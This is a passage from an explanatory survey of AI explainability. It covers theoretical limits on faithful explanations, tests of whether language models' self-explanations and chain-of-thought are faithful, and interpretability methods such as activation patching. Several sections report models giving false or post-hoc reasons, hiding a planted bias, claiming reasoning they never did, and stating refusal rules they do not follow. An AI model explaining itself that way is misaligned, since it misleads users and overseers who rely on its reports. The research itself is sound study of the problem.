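The lender may prefer to leave out the list and tell everyone the threshold rule. That rule correctly predicts 984 of the 1,024 decisions, or 96%, which would be an excellent score in most tests of explanations. But the errors always fall on the same 40 profiles. A woman who said yes eight times and was still refused will receive a false explanation every time she applies. She can see that it doesn't fit her case if the letter states the rule, but not if it says only that her answers were "not favourable enough".

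Some error of this kind is unavoidable. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler system that imitates the original, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the original must give a different output for at least one input. The proof is that if the explanation matched the original on every input, it would be a complete description of the original, so the original could not be significantly more complex than the explanation.

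Rao also argues that an explanation of a limited range of cases can be much simpler than one of the whole system. Here, the lender could tell the woman that her profile is on a list of exceptions. That explanation would be short and true, but she would probably want to know why the list exists.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the system's performance into the argument. They prove that four things can't all hold together: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and its explanation is completely faithful. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem is

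$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) \;\geq\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

In this formula, *x* is an input, *y* is the correct output, and *Q* is the probability that the AI gives *y*, so the first term is large when the AI performs badly. *ℓ* is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does with *x*. *C* is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*, and *c* is a constant that is the same for every AI.

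The idea behind the proof is that an explanation can help to compress the correct output. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities, and can use them to design a code in which likely outputs have short code words. The code word for *y* takes about −log₂ *Q* bits. Together, the explanation and the code word make a recipe for *y*, and no recipe for *y* can be shorter than the shortest one. (The remaining terms cover bookkeeping.)

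Suppose the lender's table with 40 exceptions lists the correct decisions, and the whole table counts as one output. An AI that gets every decision right has no error to count, so its explanation has to include about 240 bits for the exceptions. An AI that follows the plain threshold rule and gives each of its decisions a probability of 96% has a very short explanation, but its first term is about 244 bits. The information about the exceptions must therefore appear in either the explanation or the AI's errors.

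The theorem's practical importance depends on its assumptions. Its condition for a "completely faithful" explanation is very strict. A fixed program must be able to calculate the probability of every possible output from the explanation, to any desired precision. An explanation such as "We refused you because you have no savings" fails this test even when it is true. The condition also concerns what the AI outputs rather than how it works, unless one counts its internal states as part of the output.

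Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability, reasoning that people can't understand what they can't finish reading. Even compressed, a small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits, and someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. They call shortness necessary but not sufficient. For example, the lender's random table would fit into 147 typed characters, but nobody would learn anything from reading them.

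They can't prove that the environments of today's AI systems are complex in the required sense, because nobody can calculate *C* in practice. They offer this as a hypothesis, and point out that computers wrote text badly until there were very large models. That is reasonable evidence, but someone might still find a much smaller program that writes just as well.

The theorem also sets only a low minimum length for an explanation of a single answer. A program can simply contain the answer and print it, so *C* is never much greater than the length of the answer. The theorem therefore rules out nothing for one yes/no decision, and for a page of text the minimum is about a page at most. The requirement becomes demanding when an explanation has to cover a great many cases, as with the lender's whole table. With 30 questions instead of ten, a random table would take more than a billion bits.

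Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incompletely faithful. They are probably right about explanations of everything a large model might do. But an explanation can leave out most of a system's behaviour and still be correct in everything it states. The theorem sets no limit on such explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave nearly faithful explanations to future work.

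### Explaining, summarising and justifying

The claim that there is *no explanation without systematicity* seems false. The random system refused one applicant because of her answers, and a different answer about savings might have led it to approve her. A unificationist can refuse to call this an explanation, but it is true, and it identifies both a cause and what would have changed the result. Causal explanation does need the system to respond repeatably to something, but this is a much weaker condition than treating similar people similarly.

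The claim that there is no short general explanation without systematicity is true if "systematicity" means a pattern in the decisions. The counting argument establishes it for complete explanations. Approximate explanations vary in accuracy, and the exceptions system has a short one that is right about most people. The pattern doesn't have to exist inside the machine. A lender could store the threshold system's decisions as 1,024 separate entries, like the list of four sentences about John and Mary, and the threshold rule would still predict every one.

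The claim that there is *no justification without systematicity* is harder to assess, because the theories of explanation do not address it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "explaining" a decision can also mean justifying it, and that these theories were never meant to cover this use. Suppose the lender tells the woman that it refused her because she has no savings. In the random system, this may be a good causal explanation, but it fails as a justification because the same system refuses other people whom it would have approved if they had no savings.

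Kitcher imagines someone who accepts an argument as explaining the path of Mars but rejects an argument of the same pattern about Venus. He thinks this person's views about explanation are incoherent. A lender who counts a lack of savings against one applicant and in favour of another, and can't name any relevant difference between them, seems incoherent in the same way.

This supports the claim about justification, but decisions can have the order that justification requires without having a short description. If the lender had money for only half of a group of equally deserving applicants, it could fairly choose among them by lot. The results would have no pattern, but the lender could justify them by a general principle, as long as it told people that they had lost a draw and didn't give their savings as the reason. Similarly, a hospital might have a table of 1,024 treatments, each of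 which worked best in clinical trials for one kind of patient. If the human body is irregular enough, no short rule will reproduce that table, but the single principle of giving each patient what worked best in the trials justifies every entry.

By contrast, the table made from the digits of pi follows an exact rule that anyone can state in a sentence, but the rule gives applicants no reason to accept a refusal.

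## When a model's own account of its reasoning can be trusted

None of the lender's systems could generate explanations of its decisions. Suppose the lender replaces them with a language model that reads each application, makes a decision and writes the applicant a letter. One letter gives the reason "because your income is below $30,000".

If that reason is true, the model should also refuse other applicants who earn less than $30,000. The lender can check this by sending the model made-up applications, without knowing how the model works inside. A vaguer letter that said "Your income counted against you" would be harder to check, because it implies only that a higher income wouldn't have hurt.

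### A wrong rule or no rule

Suppose the check shows that the model approves several people who earn $25,000. It may be using a different rule, such as one based on the applicant's postcode. Or it may have no stable rule, and then any rule it stated in a letter would be false.

| | The report fits the decisions | The report doesn't fit the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **The model follows a stable rule** | It refuses people below $30,000 and gives that as the reason | It refuses people by postcode and gives income as the reason |
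| **The model follows no stable rule** | Its decisions vary, and it reports that it has no firm rule | Its decisions vary, and it gives income as the reason |

The two failures on the right need different remedies. If the model decides by postcode, better training might produce a true report of that rule. If the model has no rule, training it to report more accurately would at best move it to the bottom left, where the letters are true but applicants still can't use them to predict anything.

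Models sometimes do report their own rules correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes research in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could afterwards write "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to describe itself. In an experiment that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses, researchers trained models to make choices using randomly set preference weights, and the models could then report those weights. Common sense was no help in guessing them, since the reports of untrained models had almost no correlation with the true weights. (The training may have taught the models a fact about themselves, which they later recalled without observing their own decision process. For someone who only wants a true report, that hardly matters.)

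The bottom left of the table seems nearly empty. Mayne and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation should mention the model's uncertainty, but they never saw an explanation that did.

### Telling the failures apart

The lender could send the model the same application at five different incomes, ten times each. Here are three invented sets of results.

| Income | Refusals out of 10 if the letter is right | If the real threshold is $35,000 | If there is no stable rule |
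|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| $25,000 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| $29,000 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| $31,000 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| $36,000 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The lender can find the wrong threshold by comparing neighbouring cases, here applications with different incomes, and can tell how much of the variation is noise by repeating each application. In the last column, even someone who knew all these frequencies could do no better than predict the more common decision each time, which would be right 68% of the time on average. This figure is the noise baseline, and no explanation could let the lender predict those decisions more accurately.

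However, a model can give consistent answers without following a general rule. The random system with 1,024 table entries always gives the same profile the same decision, so it would pass any test that only repeats cases. A tester would have to compare neighbouring cases to see that its decisions have no pattern. Even then, decisions that seem to have no pattern don't prove that there is no rule, because the model may be responding to something the tester hasn't thought of.

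Another useful check is to reverse the question. If the lender asks whether Ann is a safer borrower than Ben, then whether Ben is safer than Ann, and the model answers "yes" both times, the answers can't both come from a single ranking of the two.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of this kind don't suit language models, partly because the models are too sensitive to small changes in the input. Even adding "Please answer this question" can make a model perform worse. So a failed prediction doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong. But the sensitivity also matters to the applicant, who will want to know if a polite phrase could have changed the decision. Testers can measure this sensitivity by making changes that ought to be irrelevant and counting how often the decision changes.

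### What explanations add to prediction

Early tests planted a cue in the prompt and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples where the correct answer always came first. This pattern consistently biased the models towards the first option, but their explanations generally gave a different, false reason for their answers.

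Mayne and colleagues think such tests are finding less and less, because newer models fall for planted cues less often. They also criticise Chen and colleagues' 2023 work on simulatability because its follow-up questions could depend on facts the explanation never mentioned. For example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. Predicting whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill also requires knowing how much it thinks the bill weighs.

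Their own test uses pairs of similar cases, mostly from real records, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employees who leave their jobs. The two cases in a pair differ in at most two features, except in a set of moral dilemmas. A model decides the first case and explains its decision. Five other models then predict the first model's decision in the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs.

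The score is the normalized simulatability gain introduced earlier, the share of wrong predictions that the explanation eliminates. For Qwen 3 32B, the explanations raised accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%, so the gain was

$$\frac{81.44 - 71.18}{100 - 71.18} = \frac{10.26}{28.82} \approx 35.6\%$$

| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Normalized gain (%) | Highly misleading explanations (%) |
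|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

All 18 models had a positive gain overall, between 11.0% and 36.5%. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. Gains varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain there was −30.4%.

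Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The name is a little strong, because the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The stated principle explains only the first choice, while a preference for sparing women would explain both. The experiment recorded only one answer to each version, so this pair alone can't rule out chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

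To find out how much of the shortfall was due to randomness, Mayne and colleagues had two of the models answer the second cases many times. A predictor who always knew the model's most common answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Randomness accounts for about a third of Qwen's distance from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest could come from misreported rules, from consistent decisions that follow no simple pattern, or from explanations that are true but leave too much out, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these.

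### People gain more confidence than accuracy

All the predictors in that experiment were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested 28 people. They saw GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

With the explanations, people's accuracy at predicting the model rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, which may be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations made people feel they understood the model much better but improved their predictions only slightly, if at all.

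The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the follow-up question also depended on. Sometimes they distracted participants. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly took this as a sign of what GPT-4 would answer about police officers.

In the same study, language models acting as judges gained far more from explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Some of that gain may come from a greater willingness to guess, since the judges did not always make a prediction. On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with their yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, so the gains Mayne and colleagues measured may not carry over to human readers.

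### "No" to a question and to its reverse

Logic determines how the answers to a question and its reversal should be related, so nobody has to predict anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) put 4,834 pairs of such questions to 15 models. The questions compared things like the locations of places or the release dates of films. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

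One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense, and answered "no" again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

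Either argument might convince a reader who saw it alone. But if the model had applied the hemisphere argument to both questions, it would have answered "yes" to the second.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" by at least 5 points;
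- the errors on the pair went in the same direction as that general leaning.

They describe such pairs as inconsistent with any single, stable reasoning rule, which seems to place them in the bottom right of the table. But the second and third conditions test for a stable influence that the model doesn't mention, a preference for one answer. The failure therefore combines both. The model has no stable standard for "south of", but it has a fairly stable tendency to say "no", which it justifies differently on different occasions. This 5-point leaning is a tendency, not a rule, and is far too weak to explain 198 answers out of 200.

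The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. DeepSeek R1 had a rate of 0.37%. When the researchers collected 100 answers per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, about three quarters of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria, so most weren't due to chance in sampling. The rates depended heavily on the choice of questions. Earlier versions of the test, which included more ambiguous questions, gave rates between 3.2% and 19.6%.

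In some of these pairs, the wording of the question may have affected which facts the model recalled, and the model may then have reasoned properly from those facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, only the facts were inconsistent, as when a model gave the same film two release dates. But for the median model, 18% of unfaithful pairs involved different reasoning from the same facts, which a difference in recall can't explain.

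These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them already rarely failed this test. But passing it is only weak evidence that a model's explanation of its reasoning is true, because a model that knows where India and Argentina are will answer both questions correctly whatever reasons it writes down.

### Rules about what a model will refuse

A model can also state a policy in advance. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models what they would do with requests in 45 harmful categories, then sent them such requests in separate conversations. The share of responses that fitted the model's stated rule was 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.25 for Llama 3.3 70B. But o4-mini also failed to state a testable rule more often than the other models, in 13 of the 45 categories.

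DeepSeek-V3.1 described itself as refusing every request in 34 of the categories, but it refused only 66% of the harmful requests in their original wording and 14% of the reworded versions. It may have no stable rule about these subjects, or it may follow a rule about wording, such as refusing when certain alarming phrases appear. The consistency score is equally low in both cases, so researchers would have to vary the wording and the subject separately to tell which explanation is right.

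A model's account of its reasoning is easier to check if the tester can work out the model's rule independently. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) borrows a method from economics to do this. A model makes many decisions about whether to treat patients for a disease, and the tester infers from them how many false alarms the model treats as equal to one missed case. The tester can then ask the model for that number and compare its answer with the inferred one.

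*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also infers rules from decisions, but in an experiment where the researchers told each model to act once a probability passed a given threshold. The strongest model stayed closest to the threshold, while weaker ones shifted with how the question was asked, even when the versions were supposed to be equivalent. So having no stable rule may become less of a problem as models improve, at least for simple, explicitly stated rules.

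### Does the model know something others don't?

MYCIN could print the rule it was applying because the rule was written into its program. A language model has no such list of rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the *privileged access hypothesis*, which holds that a model can still draw on information about its own computation that an outsider couldn't reliably recover from its behaviour.

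Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. They then measured the predictors' gain again.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation (%) | Gain with another model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
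| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

In every model family, predictors did better with a model's own explanation than with another model's. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, and Claude's emphasized a combination of low pay, a junior post, age and education. In a second case, the employee had been there longer and had more education, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got GPT-5.2's answer right after reading its own explanation and wrong after reading Claude's.

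Mayne and colleagues take the difference, which is statistically solid but small, as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. An outsider's explanation produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was about the subject, or about how language models generally treat it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found the same pattern in reading comprehension. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 percentage points and of other models' answers by 18.2.

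Other experiments found less evidence of self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in when a user pushed back. Their predictions were no more accurate than the ones they made about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answers did. The one reliable effect of asking in the second person, rather than about AI agents in general, was to make the answers more flattering.

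These results may be compatible. Mayne and colleagues asked for an explanation of one decision that the model had just made or was about to make, while *Strangers to Themselves* tested forecasts of general tendencies. A model might have some access to what influenced a particular decision without being able to predict its general tendencies any better than an outside observer could. If so, users have more reason to trust "your income was too low" than "I always treat applicants with the same income alike".

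### Reasoning that leads other models to the same answer

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) ask in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same conclusion. They used five open models and 100 problems that required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. They removed any explicit statement of the answer from one model's written reasoning, then gave that reasoning to the other models in place of their own.

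Agreement between the models rose from 25% to 66%, including agreement on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the problems right with its own reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model improved from 14% to 26% with GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning.

The experiment shows that the written reasoning affects what a reader concludes, although removing the stated answer only partly guards against copying, since a calculation that stops one step short almost reveals the answer. But it tests whether another model thinks the conclusion follows from the reasoning, not whether the first model reached the conclusion that way. A good argument composed afterward could do just as well.

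People may not notice when the argument is bad. In a small survey, 15 researchers in computing or healthcare rated how clear the reasoning from four set-ups was. They tended to give higher ratings to reasoning that made models agree more. The link between their ratings and how often the reasoning led models to the right answer was less clear.

### Predicting well for the wrong reason

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour without identifying its cause. If income and postcode always vary together, an explanation that cites income predicts the model's decisions as well as one that cites postcode, even when the real factor is postcode. To find the cause, a tester has to change one suspected factor and keep the others fixed.

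Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of investigation. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. An AI investigator hypothesized that the names "max" and "min" caused the error, and renamed them "a" and "b". The error then appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30. Since the renaming left the arithmetic unchanged, this is good evidence that the names caused the mistake.

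Karvonen and colleagues left unstable behaviour out of their main evaluation, such as a heroine's name changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial edit, because they didn't expect anyone to be able to predict it. Their main conclusions held without this filter, but a test that excludes cases with no stable rule can't measure how common those cases are.

A model can also propose the decisive change itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit a text, such as a film review, just enough to reverse their own verdict on it. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models had to identify the key evidence first, their edits became smaller and closer to what people considered important, but less accurate as explanations, because they reversed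 the verdict less often. Even a successful edit doesn't show that a model has identified what drove its original verdict, since changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would probably reverse the verdict of any competent model.

Developers can train models to give explanations that help predict their answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let another model predict its answers in related cases. With planted cues, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, a monitor's score at detecting the cue's influence rose by 35 points. On more general follow-up questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The method rewards a model for admitting that it deferred to the professor but doesn't discourage the deference, so it addresses inaccurate reports of the model's rules rather than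 bad rules. The improvement didn't carry over to cues that argued *against* an answer, which suggests that the models had learned something narrower than a general habit of accurate reporting.

Some claims in an explanation can't be checked with any of these tests. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a hard competition problem that asks for which whole numbers *n* an equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The answer was correct, but the model's reasoning contained no such examination. Predicting its answers to similar problems wouldn't have exposed the false claim, and a reader had to check the argument line by line to find it.

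*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts a model's reasoning off partway and asks for the answer early. If the model already gives its final answer, it probably reached that conclusion before writing the remaining steps. But this timing doesn't settle whether the stated reasons are true, because a model can write true or false reasons either before or after it reaches a conclusion.

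Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is the clearest case of a false explanation that predicts well. Someone who believed this account could correctly predict the model's answer to every sum it gets right. The account is also systematic and easy to understand, and researchers could tell it was false only because they had looked inside the model.

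## Explanations built by analysts from outside and inside the network

Analysts can build explanations that don't depend on the text a network generates about itself. But analysts have to leave things out to make the network understandable, and an explanation that fits every case they have tried may fail on a new kind of input.

### Simplified stand-ins

Analysts working from outside the network can fit a substitute model, such as a small decision tree, using only the network's decisions. They usually test it on inputs left out of the fitting, but those inputs tend to come from the same source as the rest, so a good match may not hold for inputs from a different source.

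Analysts also simplify networks from inside, by replacing one part with a simpler version and running the modified network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how far such simplified networks can be trusted. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, using 20 bracket types, and tested whether the networks could predict the closing brackets. After "( [ ] { }", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")" because only "(" is still open.

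The networks seemed to do this in two steps. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. To find it, a transformer compares a vector for the current position with one for each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues reduced these vectors to as few as four dimensions, keeping the directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training strings.

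The stand-in matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On patterns absent from training, the original was still almost perfect, but the stand-in often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the stand-in would have greatly underestimated how well the network generalised.

The squeezed vectors apparently kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. Suppose, for example, that a stand-in always closes the latest opening bracket whose depth has the right parity. After "( [ ]" it has to close the bracket at depth 1, and the latest one at an odd depth is "(", which is correct. After "( [ { } ]" it again has to close the bracket at depth 1, but the latest one at an odd depth is "{", at depth 3, so it wrongly predicts "}". Tests with only two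 levels of nesting would not reveal this error.

A simplified stand-in can also outperform the network it is meant to explain. In another simplification, the second layer could look at only one earlier bracket at a time. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original network got about 75% of the closing brackets right, and the simplified version did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that completed Java code. They simplified one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) and compared the network's predictions with the original's for words that had appeared earlier in the code. The predictions matched 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% of the time on programming languages absent from training. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. These networks were still small, and fitting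 the simplified heads to more varied data might narrow the gaps. But an analyst can't collect examples of every kind of novelty in advance.

### Testing a mechanism by changing it

Analysts can learn more by changing the network's internal activity while it runs, usually with a method called *activation patching*. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used it on subtraction problems such as "226 − 68 =".

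1. Run the network on "226 − 68 =" and note the probability it gives to 158.
2. Run it on "21 + 17 =" and record the activity of every component.
3. Run it on "226 − 68 =" again, but overwrite one component's activity with the recording from the other problem.
4. Check whether 158 has become less probable and 38 more probable.

They measured the effect of each patch with the formula

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38) - P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158) - P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

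where *P* is the probability before the patch and *P*\* the probability after it. If a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, the effect is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. A component with no influence on the answer scores 0.

The components with large effects form a candidate *circuit*, a part of the network that may be enough to do the task. To test it, the analyst replaces the activity of everything else with its average over many problems. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for arithmetic kept 96% of the full model's performance by this test. (Researchers call this score "faithfulness" too, but it measures how much of the performance the circuit preserves. It doesn't measure whether anyone has described the circuit correctly.)

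A circuit can be sufficient to produce a prediction and still omit much of the computation behind it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces how a model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown". Six small components were enough to make "her" probable, but they didn't suppress the pathways that would have led to other words. The graph that included this suppression was much larger, and the corresponding graph for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 components.

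Removing a component can mislead in the opposite direction, because the network may reach the answer another way. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) examines prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". When the researchers forced the model to work out such facts in later layers than usual, they found longer, alternative paths to the answer. An analyst who blocked only the usual path might wrongly conclude that that path had played no part.

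### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general method or by remembering answers. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and found something in between, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where later layers produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are needed for good performance. One of them is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more probable. Others respond to patterns such as an even operand or an operand within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

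No single neuron computes 226 − 68, but the neurons' contributions add up. In an invented example with three rules, each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

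The answer 158 wins although no single rule picks it out. If the last rule did not respond to this problem, 158 would tie with 157.

To check that the neurons cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons belonging to one heuristic. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the heuristics that applied to a particular problem, was enough to bring Pythia's accuracy close to zero.

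They also looked at why Llama3-8B sometimes gets a sum wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. Some heuristics have gaps. For example, one neuron responds to most even numbers but not to 226. To predict errors, an analyst therefore needs to know how strongly each neuron responds to the particular problem, as well as which heuristics the model uses.

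The evidence has some limits. The researchers chose the categories by looking for patterns people would recognise, and 9% of the important neurons fitted none of them. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single unit, and a model that reads one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

The parallel paths that Anthropic found when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 look similar to this method but simpler, since the model only has to combine the sum's approximate size with its last digit.

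### Rules and variables inside networks

Other experiments have found much more orderly mechanisms. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B puzzles made of arbitrary words. Some followed the pattern ABA, so after "cat sun cat" and "pen red pen", the model had to complete "box key" with "box". Others followed the pattern ABB. The model got 95% right, and because the words were random, it couldn't have relied on associations between them.

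Yang and colleagues proposed that different attention heads carry out three steps:

- early heads mark each word as an A or a B, according to which other word it repeats;
- middle heads work out from the examples whether an A or a B comes next;
- late heads find the word that has that role in the unfinished example.

A well-chosen patch can test whether the early heads represent roles or just words. Suppose one puzzle has "cat sun cat", "pen red pen" and "box key", and another has "sun cat cat", "red pen pen" and "key box". The correct answer to both is "box". The examples in both end with "cat" and "pen", but these words have role A in the first puzzle and role B in the second. If the early heads represent roles, copying their activity from the second puzzle into the first should make the model apply ABB to "box key" and answer "key", which is wrong for both puzzles. The patches did push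 the model towards that answer.

When Yang and colleagues switched off the heads they had identified, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. To get the same effect by switching off other heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model. The early and middle heads also carried some information about the particular words, so their roles weren't perfectly abstract, and Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as approximate.

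Llama3-70B is also one of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues found the bag of heuristics. The same network apparently does arithmetic with many partial rules and completes abstract patterns with something close to variables. The question of whether a network as a whole is internally systematic may therefore have no useful answer.

### What makes the difference

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on similar puzzles to find out when such mechanisms develop. They measured the *flip rate*, or how often changing a role's internal marker from A to B, or B to A, makes the network give exactly the answer the other rule requires.

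In one experiment, some words appeared in training only in role A and others only in role B. When every word is restricted in this way, a network can solve the puzzles without comparing words. It can memorize that "cat" is an A word, detect that the example ends with an A word, and output the A word from the unfinished example. Networks trained this way were nearly perfect on new puzzles that kept to the same roles, and so were networks whose training words could take either role. But the flip rate was 98% when all words could take either role and close to zero when none could.

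Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that former A words appeared only as B words. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed if each word had appeared in only one role during training, while networks with much larger vocabularies still succeeded. Scores on familiar puzzles would not have revealed this difference. Vegner and colleagues have such cases in mind when they insist on looking inside a model before crediting it with systematic representations.

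More varied training data generally raised the flip rate. With two rules, the rate was 5% for a vocabulary of 100 words and close to 100% for 500 or more. Increasing the number of rules to ten raised the 100-word rate to 95%. Even a plain network without attention heads reached 100% in all five runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that network architecture allows both systematic and unsystematic wiring, but here the training data determined which kind developed. These networks reproduced only part of the mechanism in Llama3-70B, marking roles in a similar way but applying the rule differently.

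Even a network with a general mechanism may not use it all the time. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on short programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", after which it had to give the value of "w". Each program had 16 such lines, many of them irrelevant. The network's accuracy rose in three stages:

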